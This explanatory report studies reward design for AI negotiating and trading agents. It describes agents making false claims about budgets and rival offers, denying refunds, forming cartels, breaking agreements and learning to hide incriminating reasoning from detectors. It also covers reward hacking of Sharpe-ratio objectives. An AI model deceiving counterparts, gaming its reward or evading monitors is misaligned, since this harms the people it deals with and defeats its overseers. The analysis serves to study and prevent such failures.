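When two parties negotiate only over price, a joint-gain reward is the same whatever price they agree on. The seller gains exactly what the buyer loses from a higher price, so the sum stays at $40 even if the buyer pays $130. The reward therefore needs a separate rule to enforce each side's limit. It does correctly penalize sales that can't produce a joint gain. For example, any sale between a buyer with a $50 limit and a seller with a $60 cost scores −10.

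Joint gain is more useful when there are several items to divide, because it favours giving each item to whoever values it more. However, the agent can usually find out what the counterpart values only by asking. Suppose a hat is worth 6 points to the agent's side and 4 to the counterpart, who claims it is worth 9. A reward based on stated values favours giving the hat away, since this scores 3 points more than keeping it. But the agent's side loses 6 points and the counterpart gains only 4 by exaggerating, so the true total falls by 2.

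The inequality penalty has the same weakness. If the bicycle seller claims a cost of $80 instead of $60, the price that appears to split the surplus evenly rises from $80 to $90.

Using the simulator's true values keeps the training score accurate, but the deployed agent still has to rely on what counterparts tell it. Training against only truthful counterparts does not teach an agent to doubt what it is told, and some counterparts will be built to mislead. The Automated Negotiation League, a competition for bargaining programs, plans to reward entrants in 2027 for how well they deceive their opponent as well as for the agreement they reach. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that a better bargaining procedure cannot fully solve the problem either.

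### Early experiments with selfish and prosocial agents

In 2018, Cao and colleagues compared agents with selfish and prosocial rewards, mainly to study how agents come to communicate. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) made the same comparison with agents negotiating contracts that had six possible clauses. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each agent, with the positive values adding up to 12 and the negative values to −12. The agents took turns proposing which clauses to include, until one repeated the other's proposal or they had made 30 proposals.

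The selfish agents' reward was the points they earned. The prosocial agents also received their own points, but only if both sides came out ahead and neither could do better without making the other worse off. Any other deal gave them −0.5. Both kinds of agent received −0.5 for failing to agree. The prosocial reward doesn't measure joint gain or penalize inequality, so it permits a very lopsided deal that meets both conditions.

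The results below come from 30,000 test negotiations. "Optimal" means the deal met the prosocial condition, and a score of 1 represents all 12 points.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Optimal deals | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents | 96.2% | 82.3% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| Two selfish agents | 88.3% | 74.9% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Selfish and prosocial | 91.9% | 86.7% | 0.73 (selfish) and 0.55 (prosocial) |

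Joint scores were highest when both agents were prosocial, as Cao and colleagues had also found. But a client choosing a reward faces a prisoner's dilemma, because the selfish reward scores higher against either kind of agent, although two selfish agents do worse than two prosocial ones. Against a prosocial agent, a selfish one scores 0.73 and a prosocial one about 0.65. Against a selfish agent, another selfish one averages about 0.62 and a prosocial one scores 0.55. This comparison is loose because Sunder and colleagues trained the agents in pairs, so each had learned to deal with its particular partner.

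The selfish reward also included a penalty for disagreement like those discussed in the previous section. If the −0.5 penalty is on the same scale as the scores, a selfish agent would accept a contract that lost its side 5 points rather than fail to agree.

### Agents that did not learn to compromise

Chawla and colleagues studied a failure that appears when an agent is rewarded for its own gain and its training partner is too agreeable. The standard method for Deal or No Deal, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017, first trains a model to imitate human negotiations. One copy of the model then trains by reinforcement learning against a second, frozen copy. Nearly 80 percent of the human negotiations ended in agreement, so the frozen copy learned to accept almost any deal, and the learning copy had little reason to make concessions. In one example, the frozen copy accepted a deal worth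 nothing to it while the learning copy took 8 of 10 points.

As remedies, Chawla and colleagues tried the fair reward with both weights at 0.75, and new training partners that had already been trained by reinforcement learning with either the own-gain or the fair reward. Both sides got zero if a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal. Combining two rewards with three partners gave six agents, and each negotiated with about 100 people.

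| Reward | Training partner | No agreement | Agent's points | Human's points | Agent's points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 6.96 |
| Own gain | Fair agent | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 6.88 |
| Own gain | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.43 |
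| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 6.12 |

The standard method, shown in the first row, got the agent the best deals when a deal was reached, but people walked away from a fifth of the negotiations. The fair reward reduced these failures to 5 or 6 percent, whichever partner the agent trained with. With the own-gain reward, training with a selfish partner cut failures to 9.7 percent, but training with a fair partner did not help, and 24.4 percent of negotiations failed. Chawla and colleagues think the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner learned to concede because it had earned nothing when both sides were stubborn.

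They single out this agent as the best of the six, mainly because its human partners also did well. The evidence that it does better for the side it represents is weaker, because its 5.90 points are close to the scores of the three fair agents and the differences in agent points across all six were not statistically significant. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the fair reward and the selfish partner reduced failures to agree than that either earned the client more.

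The fair agents were also easy to exploit. When the six agents negotiated with one another, the standard selfish agent averaged 8.67 points against the fair agent trained with the same imitation model, while the fair agent averaged 4.72. The fair reward at those averages is still about 1.8, so accepting such a deal scored better than holding out and getting nothing. But the standard selfish agent averaged only about 1 point against a copy of itself, because both copies kept repeating their demands until time ran out.

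### Scores from a judge

It is hard to write a formula for a "considerate" or "versatile" negotiator. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, let users describe the behaviour they wanted and had a language model do the scoring. The method works as follows:

1. The user gives a description of the goal or a few examples of good and bad behaviour, with short explanations.
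2. The agent completes a negotiation, and a program turns the result into text.
3. The judge model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, receives the task description, the user's material, the new negotiation and a question asking whether the agent met the goal.
4. A program converts the answer to 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the agent learns from that number.

In Deal or No Deal, the language model judge received three examples of a style such as "stubborn" or "competitive". Its judgments matched the true definition of the style about 90 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for a conventional model trained on the same examples. Agents trained with the judge's scores met the true definition in 80 percent of negotiations, close to the 84 percent for agents trained with the true definition as the reward. In a pilot with ten users, people rated the agent trained for their chosen style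 at 3.72 out of 5 and an agent trained for the opposite style at 1.56.

Even a perfectly accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if it is asked too narrow a question. Kwon and colleagues defined "competitive" as earning more points than the counterpart. A deal that gives the agent 2 points and the counterpart 1 therefore earns the full reward, while a deal that gives the agent 7 and the counterpart 8 earns nothing. The yes-or-no format also gives the agent no reason to improve a deal that already counts as competitive.

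Average accuracy can hide a judge's errors too. For the "versatile" style, which meant never making the same proposal twice, the conventional model was about as accurate as the language model. But it answered no 96 percent of the time, and was often right only because most of the agent's attempts were bad. It rarely recognized a good attempt, so the agent trained on its scores learned much less. Wrongly approving even one unusual kind of behaviour is more dangerous, because training makes that behaviour more common, and what was rare in the accuracy test can become the agent's main strategy.

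A newer approach fits a formula to human judgements. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and choose the better one. From these choices they estimated the weights in a score for buyers:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

Negotiation power measures how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's first offer towards the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio uses a model that turns text into vectors to measure how closely the description of what the buyer got matches what it wanted. MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit did, scoring 0.80 to profit's 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People evidently care about getting the right product as well as a low price.

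As a reward for reinforcement learning, however, MERIT would strongly encourage the agent to close deals. Suppose the $60 seller first asks $130 and the buyer gets exactly the bicycle it wanted, for an acquisition ratio of 1:

| Result | Buyer's gain | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $80 | $20 | 2.24 |
| Buys at $100 | $0 | 1.48 |
| Buys at $110 | −$10 | 1.36 |
| Walks away | $0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the surplus share can't fall below zero, which matches the range Oh and colleagues give. The zero for walking away is an inference from their results. One buyer that completed only 5.6 percent of its negotiations averaged 0.154, which would be hard to explain if failed negotiations earned much.

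The acquisition ratio therefore works like a large bonus for agreement. Negotiation power has the same problem as discount rewards, since the same $80 purchase scores higher if the seller starts at $180. The surplus formula also fails when there are no gains from trade. If the buyer's limit is $50 and the seller's cost is $60, a purchase at $60 gives the buyer a perfect surplus share of (50 − 60) ÷ (50 − 60) = 1, despite a $10 loss.

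Oh and colleagues described MERIT to models in prompts and separately trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to imitate negotiations that people had preferred. They did not train agents with MERIT as a reward. In negotiations where the buyer could choose among several products, imitation raised the model's MERIT from 0.99 to 1.46 and its deal rate from 65 to 93 percent. If failed negotiations score zero, its MERIT per completed purchase rose only from 1.51 to 1.57, so most of the improvement came from closing more deals. Closing more deals may be what a buyer wants when every negotiation has a surplus, but the same training could do harm when some negotiations have none.

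Judges can also over-reward agreeableness, especially when the judge is the counterpart. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the fair agents, which earned 6.28 points per completed deal, than with the selfish ones, which earned 6.79. An agent rewarded for the other side's satisfaction could raise its score by giving away its client's money. Using a model to imitate the counterpart's ratings adds the model's own errors, and the agent could learn wording that the model rates highly but people don't.

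### Whether selfishness serves selfish ends

A client who doesn't care about the other party might still want an agent that behaves considerately, if counterparts respond by agreeing to better deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) tested a version of this idea in a competition. Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in 180,098 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The study measured each agent's warmth and dominance and estimated how both traits related to its results.

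Across all negotiations, including failures, warm agents earned more points than cold ones in the rental and job scenarios and claimed more value in the chair sale, because they reached more deals. In completed deals alone, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the rental and job scenarios. Dominant agents earned more per deal but more often failed to reach one. After counting these failures, dominant agents still claimed more value in the chair sale, but dominance had no significant overall effect on points in the other two scenarios.

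MIT Sloan (2026) describes an agent that was told fairness did not matter, "only winning". Counterparts often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Another agent was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for itself and left counterparts with a good impression. Both prompts had selfish aims and differed mainly in method.

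The competition is therefore not strong evidence against an own-gain reward. If such a reward counts every failed negotiation and warmth prevents enough failures, training can favour warmth without a separate term for it. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job scenarios also had the second-highest satisfaction ratings from counterparts. Its prompt told it to prepare carefully, keep its reasoning private and work out what the other side might want. But a reward based on own gain alone would also have rewarded another agent for tricking counterparts into revealing their private positions. That agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

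Vaccaro and colleagues tested prompted agents, so their results do not show that reinforcement learning would teach an agent to be warm. An agent that trains only against partners who accept everything is never penalized for being cold, as happened with the standard method in Deal or No Deal. The competition also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. With so many negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. The link between dominance and failed deals is more likely to carry over to trained agents, because a demanding agent needs its counterpart to stay in the negotiation.

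That willingness varies with the counterpart's alternatives. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will stay even if treated badly. An agent rewarded for its own gain and trained against suppliers with nowhere else to sell could learn to be cold because coldness doesn't reduce its reward, and then lose deals with suppliers who have other customers.

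## False claims, pressure and rule-breaking that the reward does not count

A reward can leave out how an agent gets its price as easily as it leaves out warmth. Suppose one attempt by the bicycle buyer brings the seller down to $70 by pointing out a worn chain, and another reaches $70 by inventing a rival seller. Both capture 75 percent of the surplus and earn the same reward. If the invented rival works more often than the worn chain, training will make it more common. The argument that this happens in general has four premises:

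1. The reward depends only on the final terms.
2. Some false or coercive statements improve those terms.
3. The agent can produce such statements.
4. Training finds them.

If all four are true, training selects false and coercive statements even though no one rewards them directly. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. Under GRPO, attempts that contain such a statement only need to score better than the rest of their group. Suppose two of eight attempts invent a rival and buy at $70, earning a reward of 0.75 each, while six honest attempts buy at $80 and earn 0.5 each. The dishonest attempts each get an advantage of +1.73, and the honest ones get −0.58.

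Many rewards depend on little besides the final terms. Bergemann and colleagues also score consistency, but only between an agent's actions at different prices, so a buyer can lie about its limit without lowering its score if it sticks to the lie. A judge that reads the whole conversation could score honesty, but only if the developer asks it to.

### Feigned interest and false agreement

Researchers noticed deceptive tactics in some of the first negotiating agents that learned from conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained these agents to imitate human negotiations and then used reinforcement learning, an approach that became standard. Before each message, their strongest agent also simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten possible replies, then sent the reply with the highest expected score.

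Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" in which their agents showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession, but they give no count. In their example, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for the hats and four books, then offered to let the human have the books. It got all 10 possible points, and the human got 6. Asking for the books was misleading, but it wasn't a false statement. The only claim in the conversation that looks plainly false came from the human, who said the ball would bring them nothing when it was worth 2 points.

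It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to the tactic. The planning step could have found it alone, and a greedy opening demand followed by a retreat would look the same to an observer. Comparing how often the agent asked for worthless items before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate these explanations.

Another habit has a clearer link to the score. The agents often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human negotiations, people rarely kept bargaining after such words. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned this pattern, so a false signal of agreement seemed likely to get an offer accepted.

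The score also didn't depend on whether the agents used words with their usual meanings. When both agents learned at once, their language drifted away from human English, so the standard method freezes one copy. Lewis and colleagues also gave the learning copy a round of imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates. Without safeguards like these, nobody can check whether an agent's statements are true, because the words have changed meaning.

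Chawla and colleagues later used the same method and found that people often walked away from hard bargainers. The strongest agent averaged 8.3 points against the imitation model but only 4.6 against people, largely because 43 percent of its negotiations with people failed.

### A buyer that can "go no higher"

Modern language models can make more specific false claims. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer on a reward based on its share of the surplus. In a sample negotiation, the buyer has $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer can't see the seller's cost, which is $23.24.

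The buyer offers $10 and then $25, and the seller asks for $35. In its private reasoning, the buyer calls $35 "viable" because it is under the budget, but it tells the seller, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts, noting in its private reasoning that the buyer has capped its offer at $30.

Liu and colleagues present this line as persuasion, and it may well have persuaded the seller, but it is false. The buyer could have gone $26 higher and had just judged a price $5 higher acceptable. The seller took the line as information about the buyer's limit, though someone might defend it as a convention of haggling in which "I can go no higher" means only "I don't want to". The buyer could have kept its budget private without a false claim by offering $30 and not mentioning a limit.

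Paying $35 would have given the buyer 64 percent of the surplus, and paying $30 gave it 79 percent. If the false claim caused the lower price, it added 0.15 to the reward. But the seller also considered the profit at $30 reasonable, so it might have accepted that price without the claim. Rerunning the seller's last turn many times, with and without the claim, would measure its effect.

The untrained buyer, negotiating for the same cologne, offered $50, then truthfully told the seller that its maximum budget was $56. It paid $56 and earned a reward of zero. But two transcripts are weak evidence that training made false claims more common. The instructions for both buyers include a sample reply with the words "I'm tight on budget", and the trained buyer's opening message is almost a copy of it. The seller, which had no training in negotiation, also misstated its limit by saying it couldn't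 go below $30, so language models can evidently make such claims without this kind of training.

Even a rare tactic is also likely to appear many times during training. Liu and colleagues ran 512 negotiations per update for 60 updates, or 30,720 in all. A false claim that initially appears in one negotiation in a thousand would appear about 31 times, even if it never became more common. Training wouldn't necessarily reinforce it, because the other statements in each negotiation also affect the score.

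The paper tracks reward, surplus share, opening offers, deal rate, the length of negotiations and offers above the budget, none of which measures honesty. It says the buyer gained surplus late in training through "persuasion", but these measures can't show whether the buyer used good arguments or false ones. A basic check would be easy because the simulator stores both sides' limits, so a program could count how often a stated limit differs from the real one.

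### When dishonesty and pressure pay

A false claim may cost more than it gains if the two sides will deal with each other again. Suppose the claim gains g dollars now, the other side discovers it with probability q, and discovery costs L dollars in lost future business. The claim pays only if

g > q × L

Inventing a rival offer that saves $10 and has a 20 percent chance of discovery isn't worthwhile if discovery would lose future business worth more than $50. In the training by Liu and colleagues, each negotiation lasts at most six rounds and has no effect on later ones. The agent therefore has no future business to lose, and any false claim with a positive gain is worth making. Training on one-off negotiations leaves out a major reason why even a selfish client might want an honest agent.

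Adding repeat deals to training would discourage only some lies. The cologne seller will probably never learn the buyer's budget, so q stays near zero however long they do business. Reputation better deters lies that are eventually discovered, such as a false description of goods. Even then, it works only if counterparts can recognize the agent that lied, which is hard if agents can trade under new names.

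Pressure can work without false claims, but its benefit to the seller depends on the buyer. Liu and colleagues also tested buyers against a seller instructed to use insults and threats. A buyer's deal rate minus its average reward roughly estimates the seller's average share of the surplus. Against the trained Qwen3 buyer, the insulting seller got about 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for a neutral seller. Against Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both sellers got about 57 percent, because lost deals cancelled out the better prices. Training a seller against the Qwen3 buyer would therefore reward insults more than training it against Kimi.

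### Training for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) counted the false claims models made before and after training. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

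GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between two messages about the same source. One method trained the model to imitate the message most readers preferred and the reasoning that led to it. The other also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. Both methods select messages by their appeal to the audience without checking whether they are true, though neither method is GRPO. GPT-4o then compared the models' messages with the sources and flagged false or unsupported claims.

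In each pair below, the first figure is for training on choices alone, and the second is for training on choices and comments. The win rate is how often readers preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
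| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, despite instructions to stay truthful. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false claims nearly tripled as the posts became more popular. The sales results are weaker evidence, because Qwen's flagged pitches rose only from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, which could easily be chance, and the trained model barely won more customers. An audience doesn't always reward falsehood, since Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

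The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, so together they don't describe the trade-off under either one. The method that raised sales by 6.3 percent increased Llama's flagged pitches by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of the total.

Human participants chose the trained Llama's product description over the untrained one in 520 of 925 comparisons. The improvement carried over to human readers, but this doesn't show that false claims caused it. The trained models may have written more specific pitches, which left more room for error. For a Garmin watch case, the untrained pitch didn't mention the material, while one trained model described "high-quality materials" and the other "soft and flexible silicone", though the product listing doesn't mention silicone. Comparing the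 win rates of pitches with and without unsupported claims would test more directly whether such claims attract customers. If they do, training will favour them whether they began as deliberate deception or as mistakes.

### A profit goal in a prompt

Agents can also engage in misconduct without any training for the task. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business tasks. They had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three competitors and could email them. The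 agents were instructed to maximize profit, and the instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and some invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Three agents formed a price cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke down when one of them found another selling below the agreed prices. The agents paid $2 a day plus a fee for the tokens they used, so thinking about complaints cost them money. Some weighed refund requests carefully at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. The Harvard Gazette reports a "broad pattern" of misconduct but gives no rates for individual models.

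The profit goal in this vending experiment was an instruction in a prompt, not a reward used in training. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which the company's Claude model ran a real office shop, used a similar prompt: "Your task is to generate profits". Unlike a training reward, a prompt does not change a model's weights. The vending experiment is therefore evidence that current models can behave this way, and sometimes do in pursuit of profit, but not that a profit reward taught them to. If a developer trained agents on their final bank balance, refusing a refund would raise the reward unless it drove away enough customers, so training could make this existing tactic more common.

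In *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime*, a 2026 study, agents prompted to maximize company profit also suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime in most cases. But a profit goal doesn't have the same effect on every model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, had largely stopped using such tactics.

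Honest agents can also win. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an interest in that comparison because OpenAI makes GPT-5.5. If he is right, a profit reward could favour honest strategies that earn more overall, even if some individual lies would still raise profit.

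In a later contest, agents broke promises to competitors even though they dealt with them repeatedly. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Vending Times counted two broken agreements by Sol, one by Kimi K3 and 11 by Claude Opus 5. It also credits Opus 5 with the highest average balance, $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which each model ran a business alone. By TechFeed's account, Sol won the competitive round with about $7,400, and Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, came second with about $7,000.

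### Penalties, rules and restricted messages

A developer can subtract a penalty F from the reward whenever a detector flags a false statement. If the detector flags a fraction d of false statements, a lie that adds g to the reward before the penalty raises the expected reward only when g is greater than d × F. The cologne buyer's claim added up to 0.15 to the reward, so if the detector flagged 30 percent of lies, the penalty would have to be above 0.5 to deter it.

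Some lies are harder to detect than others, and training favours the ones the detector misses. A program can check "I can go no higher" against the buyer's budget, but "high-quality materials" is too vague to disprove, and "other sellers have been very flexible" only hints at a rival offer. If the detector catches 2 percent of such hints, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the agent's reward by only 0.01 per hint on average. Raising the penalty makes true statements risky too if the detector sometimes flags them by mistake. A detector that reads the agent's private reasoning has a similar weakness, because the agent may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. A lie detector also does not catch threats that the agent would really carry out.

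Penalties work better when a program can check the behavior exactly. Liu and colleagues gave the buyer a reward of −1 for any offer above its budget, and such offers fell from 10.35 percent before training to 0.10 percent afterwards. A similar check could cover statements about the buyer's budget.

A hard rule forbids certain conduct however much it would earn. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey the law. That requirement could rule out the claim about silicone, which El and Zou say might count as deceptive under US consumer protection law. It might still allow the cologne buyer's claim, which many people would regard as ordinary haggling.

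The wording of a rule also matters less than how the developer enforces it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that task-specific prohibitions reduced language models' compliance with unethical requests but usually did not eliminate it. A separate program that blocks forbidden messages doesn't rely on the model to comply, but an agent can get around it in ways the program doesn't check. For example, an agent that can't discuss prices with competitors can still copy their prices.

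The most restrictive option is to remove free text. A buyer that can only make an offer, accept, reject or quit can't invent a rival seller. Sunder and colleagues' contract agents negotiated in much this way, by proposing clauses. But offers can mislead without words. The 2017 agent could have feigned interest in the books by including them in a proposal, and a buyer that repeats an offer of $30 suggests that $30 is its limit. Removing free text also prevents honest messages that could help both sides, such as messages about which goods each one needs most.

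A less drastic restriction lets the agent choose messages while a program supplies the facts. The agent could mention another offer only if the client's records contained one, and the program would fill in the price. This would block invented offers, but the agent could still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. For instance, a seller's agent could mention a bicycle's new tyres and leave out its cracked frame.

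## Rewards for agents that trade and manage money

An agent that trades shares sends orders rather than messages, so it has fewer ways to lie than a negotiator. A program can also compute the value of its portfolio at any moment, which makes its reward look easier to write. But an investor cares about what the agent will earn and how much it might lose, and past gains can be a poor guide to both.

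### From profit to the Sharpe ratio

Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained programs on several financial objectives and called profit the most natural one for a trader who doesn't mind risk, but most investors do. Suppose a bet gains 42 percent or loses 38 percent with equal probability. Its average return is 2 percent, so an agent rewarded for profit will prefer it to a certain 1 percent. But an agent that reinvests everything is left with 88 cents of each dollar after one gain and one loss. Rewarding the logarithm of each period's growth avoids this mistake, because the logarithms add up to the logarithm of total growth.

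Another option is to subtract a penalty for risk from the measure of performance. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) penalizes drawdown, the fall in a portfolio from its highest value so far. At each step, the penalty is proportional to the square of any increase in drawdown. A drawdown that grows by 10 percentage points in one step is penalized ten times as much as one that grows by one point in each of ten steps, even though the total loss is the same. A portfolio that stays down without falling further adds no penalty.

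The most widely used measure of return for risk is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy that beats cash by 1 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 2 percent, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The ratio describes a whole period, so it doesn't directly give an agent a score after each trade. Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio fills this gap by estimating how much the latest return changes the ratio. It keeps running averages of the returns and their squares, and gives more weight to recent ones. With some rearrangement, the score for a new return is

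score = z + (S ÷ 2) × (1 − z²)

where S is the Sharpe ratio so far and z is how many standard deviations the new return is above the running average. For the strategy with a ratio of 0.5, the scores are:

| New monthly return | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | −3.0 | −5.00 |
| 0% | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 4.5 | −0.31 |

The score peaks at a 5 percent return. A 10 percent return scores the same as no return, because the standard deviation counts an unusually good month as risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also uses a reward based on downside deviation, which counts only losses as risk, so it doesn't penalize large gains this way.

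Another drawback of the differential version is that it only approximates the Sharpe ratio, so an agent can learn a policy that is suboptimal for the ratio itself. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points this out and proposes a way to train on the exact ratio, which removes the approximation error but not the weaknesses of the ratio.

### A loss that hasn't happened yet

Suppose a strategy gains 1 percent a month with probability 0.99 and loses 50 percent otherwise. Selling insurance against market crashes has roughly this pattern, since the seller collects a small premium most months and occasionally pays out a large sum. To keep the arithmetic simple, let cash earn nothing. The strategy's true average return is then

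0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 50% = 0.49% a month

The strategy's monthly returns have a standard deviation of about 5.1 percent, so its true monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.1. The probability of 36 months without a loss is 0.99 to the power 36, or about 70 percent. Over those months the strategy would gain 43 percent and its monthly returns would not vary, so its measured Sharpe ratio would have no finite value. If the returns also fluctuated by 0.5 percent a month, the measured ratio would be about 2, or about twenty times the true ratio.

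An ordinary strategy that averages 0.8 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4 percent has a higher average return than the crash insurer and twice its Sharpe ratio. But an agent that trains on a history without a crash will learn to sell the insurance if its reward is profit, log growth or the Sharpe ratio, because no formula can penalize a loss that is missing from the data. The Sharpe ratio makes the error worse because it rates a position without losses as low-risk, which may lead the agent to borrow to enlarge the position.

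A longer history helps, but the developer would need about 25 years of monthly data to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash. Simulated histories can be any length, but they contain crashes only if someone adds them, and only at the frequency that person chooses.

### Raising the ratio without skill

Even a complete and accurate record can give a misleading Sharpe ratio. Suppose a strategy returns 0, 2 or 10 percent with equal probability. Its average return is 4 percent and its Sharpe ratio is 0.93. An agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio can hack that reward by giving away everything it earns above 4 percent, which lowers its average return to 2 percent but raises its Sharpe ratio to 1.22.

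An agent could sell its largest potential gains, instead of giving them away, by selling call options. The seller of a call option receives a fee now and gives up any rise in a share above a set price. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), by William Goetzmann, Jonathan Ingersoll, Matthew Spiegel and Ivo Welch, derives the combinations of options that produce the highest expected Sharpe ratio, none of which requires predicting the market.

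An agent can also manipulate the ratio by reacting to its own record. Suppose it trades for 36 months, each with an expected return of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percent, and can change only the size of its bets. If it gets lucky and averages 2 percent a month in the first half, it maximizes its expected ratio for the whole period by cutting its bets to about 47 percent of their usual size. This protects the good start and raises the overall ratio from about 0.58 to 0.62. If it averages only 0.2 percent in the first half, it does best by making its bets about 2.4 times larger, which raises the ratio from about 0.17 to 0.19. A client would not want an agent to more than double its risk because its record looked poor. A trading agent that can see its past returns could learn both adjustments if it is rewarded for its final Sharpe ratio.

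*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2007, looks for a measure whose expected value a manager without special information cannot raise by departing from a benchmark such as the whole market. The 2007 version shows that manipulation can substantially raise popular measures even when trading costs are high.

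A manipulation-proof measure has to satisfy several conditions. It must always increase with returns, so that giving money away never helps. It must penalize risk, so that extra gambles with no expected gain don't help either. It must score each period independently of the others, which removes the benefit of adjusting to a good or bad start. It also has to be consistent with how markets price risk and give the same result for large and small funds. These conditions lead to an average of a power function:

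measure = ln(average of x^(1 − ρ)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here x is the value a dollar in the portfolio grows to over one period, divided by the value a dollar in cash grows to, and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk. When the period is a month, the result is the guaranteed monthly return above cash that the investor would consider as good as the portfolio's returns. The measure also suits reinforcement learning, because a developer can reward each step with x^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), without an approximation like the differential Sharpe ratio.

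Applied to the crash insurer, the measure gives a sensible verdict if it includes the crashes at their true frequency:

| Monthly measure | True value | After three years without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.49% | 1.00% |
| Average log growth | 0.29% | 1.00% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.10 | No finite value |
| Manipulation-proof, ρ = 2 | −0.02% | 1.00% |
| Manipulation-proof, ρ = 3 | −0.52% | 1.00% |

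The strategy is clearly worse than cash with ρ at 3 but about as good as cash with ρ at 2, so the developer still has to decide how much risk the client will accept. The last column shows a more serious problem: the manipulation-proof measure is correct on average across histories, including the 30 percent that contain a crash, but a developer usually has only one history. If that history has no crash, the measure is as wrong as the average return.

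### The best of many backtests

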